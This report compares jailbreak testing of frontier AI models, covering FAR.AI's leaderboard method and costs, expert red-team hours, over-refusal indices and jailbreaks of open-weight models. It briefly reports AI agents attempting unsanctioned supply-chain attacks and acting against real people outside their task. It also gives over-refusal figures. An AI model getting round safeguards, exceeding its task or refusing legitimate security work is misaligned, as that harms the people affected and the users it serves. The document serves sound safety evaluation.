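Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran 1,500 prepared attacks against the flagship models of four companies in July for FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*. A program assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random from 67 known building blocks, and one experienced tester chose the combinations for the other 500.

The testers tried to get answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Running every attack on every request would have taken too many resources, so they first tried each attack on eight requests per area. Attacks that worked on at least half of these were tried on 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half were tried on all 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it then succeeded on at least 75 percent of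 the requests in an area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |

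For Grok and Gemini, the cost is what FAR.AI spent on the models' API divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. This figure is for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and it excludes wages and the risk that the vendor closes the account during the search. Timm and colleagues also made a stricter estimate, which discounts near-duplicate jailbreaks and includes the cost of confirming that one works reliably. By this estimate, the cheapest area to break cost $102 on Grok 4.5 and $307 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The costs depend on the method, but the models ranked in the same order under every setting the testers tried.

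The $14,200 was calculated differently, because there was no jailbreak to put a price on. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, a tester can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such attacks would work. Timm and colleagues calculated what an attacker would expect to spend if the true success rate were at that limit. The figure therefore depends mostly on the size of the test, and ten times as many attacks, all failing, would give a price about ten times higher for the same model. Grok 4.5 has the same figure for biology, where neither search found a universal jailbreak, but that doesn't show that its biology safeguards are as strong as Fable 5's.

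FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates the result for Grok. It says $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked "across every domain we tested", but a jailbreak had to be universal in only one area to count, and none was universal in biology.

The automated grading missed 23.6 percent of the real jailbreaks in 600 answers that FAR.AI's staff checked by hand. At that rate, an attack that worked on 90 percent of requests would appear to work on about 69 percent and fall short of the threshold. The grading probably missed few jailbreaks on the best-defended models, because the staff found none in 100 answers from GPT-5.5 and 100 from Claude Opus 4.7. Nobody checked whether the dangerous answers were correct, so a successful jailbreak doesn't prove that an attacker would get usable help.

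When FAR.AI says that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held", it means that they resisted these 1,500 attacks in ordinary chat during one week of July. The attacks were all fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out programs that adjust an attack to the model's responses, which can be particularly effective against the strongest safeguards but cost much more to run. In February, UK AISI had announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI rightly calls its result "not a certificate of safety", since other attacks might still succeed. The result for the two weaker models is more conclusive, because a working jailbreak proves that a weakness exists. Even that result is dated, because Google has since released Gemini 4.

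### Success per attempt

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers newer models, estimates the chance that a single attempt gets help with a chemical or biological weapon. GPT-6.2 Astra's rates are 1.4 percent for chemical weapons and 2.9 percent for biological ones, while those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon are 5.7 and 6.2 percent. Google's model is therefore two to four times as likely to help, a much smaller difference than the hundredfold one on FAR.AI's leaderboard. But the two scales measure different things, because Gray Swan counts an attack that works once as a success, while FAR.AI counts only attacks that work on most of an area's requests.

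A rate of 1.4 percent is only slightly reassuring when attackers can retry, and an average doesn't show how much skill matters. In Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8 percent of the messages succeeded. Only 1,179 people had any success, and they averaged about 133 successes each. The 2.8 percent rate is therefore too high for the typical participant and probably too low for a skilled one. Gray Swan counts each message as an attempt, so a conversation that succeeds on its tenth message presumably counts as nine failures and one success.

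### Expert hours

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given when GPT-5 was new, Davies reported that UK AISI's red team had broken every system it tested. The time needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. It also varied by subject, from about 10 minutes for some harmful content to 5 hours for biological misuse. A model's general ability hardly predicted its resistance, which suggests that vendors have to work on safeguards directly and can't expect them to improve just because a model is more capable.

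An outside attacker would normally need longer than the institute's experts, who have had special access. OpenAI has given the institute prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with some guardrails removed. It has also switched off individual safeguards so that testers could examine the others separately. In addition, the hours counted can leave out time the experts spent building tools earlier. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the team using a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to one unnamed system until it answered.

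The institute has published little evidence on the newest models. Anthropic lists the institute among the outside testers of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and concludes from all the testing, including its own, that breaking them is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The institute's list of red-team posts up to 23 November includes none devoted to those safeguards, so this assessment comes from the company that built them. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic then released Fable 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. The institute can still test the model after release, but by then the safeguards are harder for Anthropic to change.

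OpenAI gave UK AISI access to GPT-6 Astra before release. For UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), testers switched off the cyber classifiers to see which attacks the model would attempt without permission. Because the classifiers were off, the test can't show how hard they are to bypass. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after AI agents in one of them took action against real people outside their task. By 1 October, the institute could resume most of its testing.

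### Refusals of harmless requests

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on all the measures above. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Safety Index, which corrects for this. The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives refusals more weight.

If refusing harmful requests counted twice as much as answering harmless ones, a model that refused everything would score 67 out of 100. A model that handled 90 percent of each kind correctly would score 90, but so would one that refused 96 percent of harmful requests and answered only 78 percent of harmless ones. A developer who builds medical software should therefore look at the two percentages separately.

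The index combines results from five tests of 56 models. One is based on FORTRESS, which Scale AI designed to measure both robustness and over-refusal because most tests measure only one. Artificial Analysis created another, which checks whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. The index leaves out subjects where the right answer depends heavily on judgement or context, which makes scoring easier but excludes many disputed cases.

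Tests of over-refusal also become less useful over time. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes a set of 450 prompts, some of which only sound dangerous while others really are. The lab lists it as saturated, meaning it no longer separates good models from better ones. A high score on such a test does not rule out many mistaken blocks in real security or biology work.

### Why the results disagree

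The same model can look unbreakable in one test and weak in another.

| Model | FAR.AI, July 2026 | Another test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | No universal jailbreak | UK AISI found one after six hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No universal jailbreak | UK AISI found some in every round before launch |
| Claude Fable 5 | No universal jailbreak | 0DIN found eleven working jailbreaks on launch day |

UK AISI's experts could adapt their attacks to each model and had more information about its safeguards than FAR.AI's toolkit used. OpenAI also worked on fixing the jailbreaks UK AISI reported, so FAR.AI may have tested stronger safeguards. That is hard to confirm for GPT-5.5. *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* notes that a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying OpenAI's fix.

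0DIN's finding of eleven narrow jailbreaks in June and FAR.AI's finding of no universal ones in July can both be accurate. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty and keeps a catalogue of jailbreaks, counted any that worked, including those that might unblock only one kind of answer. It also tested Fable 5 before the June withdrawal, while FAR.AI tested it after Anthropic had added a classifier.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, while Astra refused 91.5 percent. OpenAI presents the difference as an improvement in the model's own refusals. Classifiers may stop many of the requests that the model doesn't refuse. FAR.AI tested the whole service, so Sol could do badly in OpenAI's tests and still do well in FAR.AI's.

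Rankings seem to carry over from one test to another better than success rates do. F5 (2026), a security company with its own index, also ranked Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. A buyer can reasonably treat Grok 4.5 as easier to misuse than Fable 5, but can't convert a 2.9 percent success rate into dollars or hours.

### Models that anyone can download

The enforcement described so far fails once someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, because the developer never receives the requests. That person can also leave out the external classifiers, leaving only the refusals built into the model. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* notes a growing body of research showing that these refusals are brittle and easy to bypass.

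In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, for FAR.AI. The model refused every harmful request made plainly. They then tried three attacks, which took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours of effort, and got harmful answers 98 to 100 percent of the time in every area. The quickest was a public jailbreak for the previous model, which worked unchanged. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

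MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, calls the difference between a model's safety score with and without attacks its "Resilience Gap". DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gap would be close to the maximum, and testing it only with plain requests would have made it look perfectly safe.

Struppek and colleagues ran these attacks through DeepSeek's official API, where the company can still add classifiers like those of Anthropic or OpenAI. But it can't repair copies of its models people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak that works on those copies will keep working.

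The remaining restriction is the licence. Meta's policy for Llama 4, for example, forbids circumventing or removing its safety measures. To enforce such a rule, a developer must first discover the breach. That is possible when a company sells a product built on an altered model or someone publishes the altered weights under their own name, but close to impossible when one person runs the model at home. A developer who finds the culprit can withdraw the licence or sue, but neither step deletes the copies, and someone planning a serious crime is unlikely to worry about a breach of contract.

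Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company such as Groq, which can apply its own terms and close accounts. This restores some of the control that the developer gave up, but a banned customer can switch to another host or rent a machine and run the same weights.

How much this matters depends on how capable the downloadable models are. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer lag in cybersecurity. In August, F5 said the capability gap was narrowing while the security gap stayed the same. Abilities that vendors of closed models guard today may therefore be available without effective safeguards within months.

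### Misuse that moves to another vendor

An attacker needs to get past only the easiest model that can do the job. If Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 can all help with a particular attack, the attacker can find a jailbreak for Grok for about $58, on FAR.AI's averages. Making Fable 5 ten times harder to break would not change that cost. If SpaceXAI made Grok as resistant as Fable 5, the attacker would turn to Gemini and pay $278. Anthropic's safeguards determine the price only if Fable 5 is the only model that can do the work.

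This also makes a strict vendor's enforcement figures hard to interpret. If Anthropic detects fewer attempts after tightening a safeguard, some people may have given up and others may have switched to another vendor, as Zhipu's researchers did. That vendor may detect less, so defenders as a group can end up knowing less about an attacker than they did before the switch.

Strict safeguards can drive honest customers as well as attackers to other models, so a vendor can lose paying customers without preventing the attack. Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics* advertises that a newer version of DeepSeek's model refused none of 840 security tasks and cost half as much per success as the highest-scoring model in the test. Fireworks sells access to the model, so it has a reason to promote it, but a security firm whose legitimate requests keep being refused will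 find the offer attractive. When FAR.AI was preparing its leaderboard, Timm and colleagues used open-weight models to rate test requests because closed models often refused.

An attacker refused by one model doesn't always succeed with another. FAR.AI thinks they will probably try several, and may then settle for something less harmful or attract the attention of security staff. None of the tests above measures how often either happens. Both seem more likely with impulsive people than with an organised group that can compare models in advance.

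FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard for every frontier vendor, based on defences that competitors have already described publicly and deployed. Governments could require vendors to meet it before buying their models. This would make the least protected hosted model harder to attack, which matters because attackers can choose the easiest target. The best-defended vendors needed more than a year to develop their layered safeguards, but others can now copy much of that work. The standard would do little about weights that people have already downloaded.

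### Whether the delay justifies the burden

The best argument for imperfect safeguards is that they make attacks slower and less reusable. Seven hours of expert work is an obstacle to most people, and Gleave and Barton-Cooper write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, so the attacker may have to repeat the work. Gleave was fairly pessimistic about defences against misuse until recently, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, which links his change of view partly to the rise of reasoning models. Vendors can monitor these models' reasoning for signs of a harmful answer before the user sees it.

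Safeguards also delay misuse. If open-weight models are six or seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, a closed vendor that restricts a new ability to find software flaws gives defenders roughly that long to use it first and fix what they find. This delay is less useful in biology, which has no equivalent of a quick patch, so the case for safeguards there depends more on keeping the information from as many people as possible.

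Katie Moussouris, however, objects that safeguards slow down defenders while attackers can use other models. This objection is hard to answer for tasks that an open-weight model already does well. Blocking such a task stops only people who won't bother to switch models, and it slows everyone else down.

The objection is weaker where one vendor's model can do something that no other model can, since attackers then cannot switch to another. In principle, vendors can also reduce the burden without weakening protection. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is both safer with harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones than GPT-5.6 Sol. In SecureBio's biology tests, however, Astra with its safeguards blocked more of both kinds of request.

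The most defensible policy is to reserve strict blocks for abilities that few models have, and to reconsider each block as other models catch up. For each kind of blocked request, a vendor could record which downloadable models can already answer it and update the record every few months. If a free model can do the work equally well, the vendor should have to show that the block still stops enough misuse to justify turning away honest requests.
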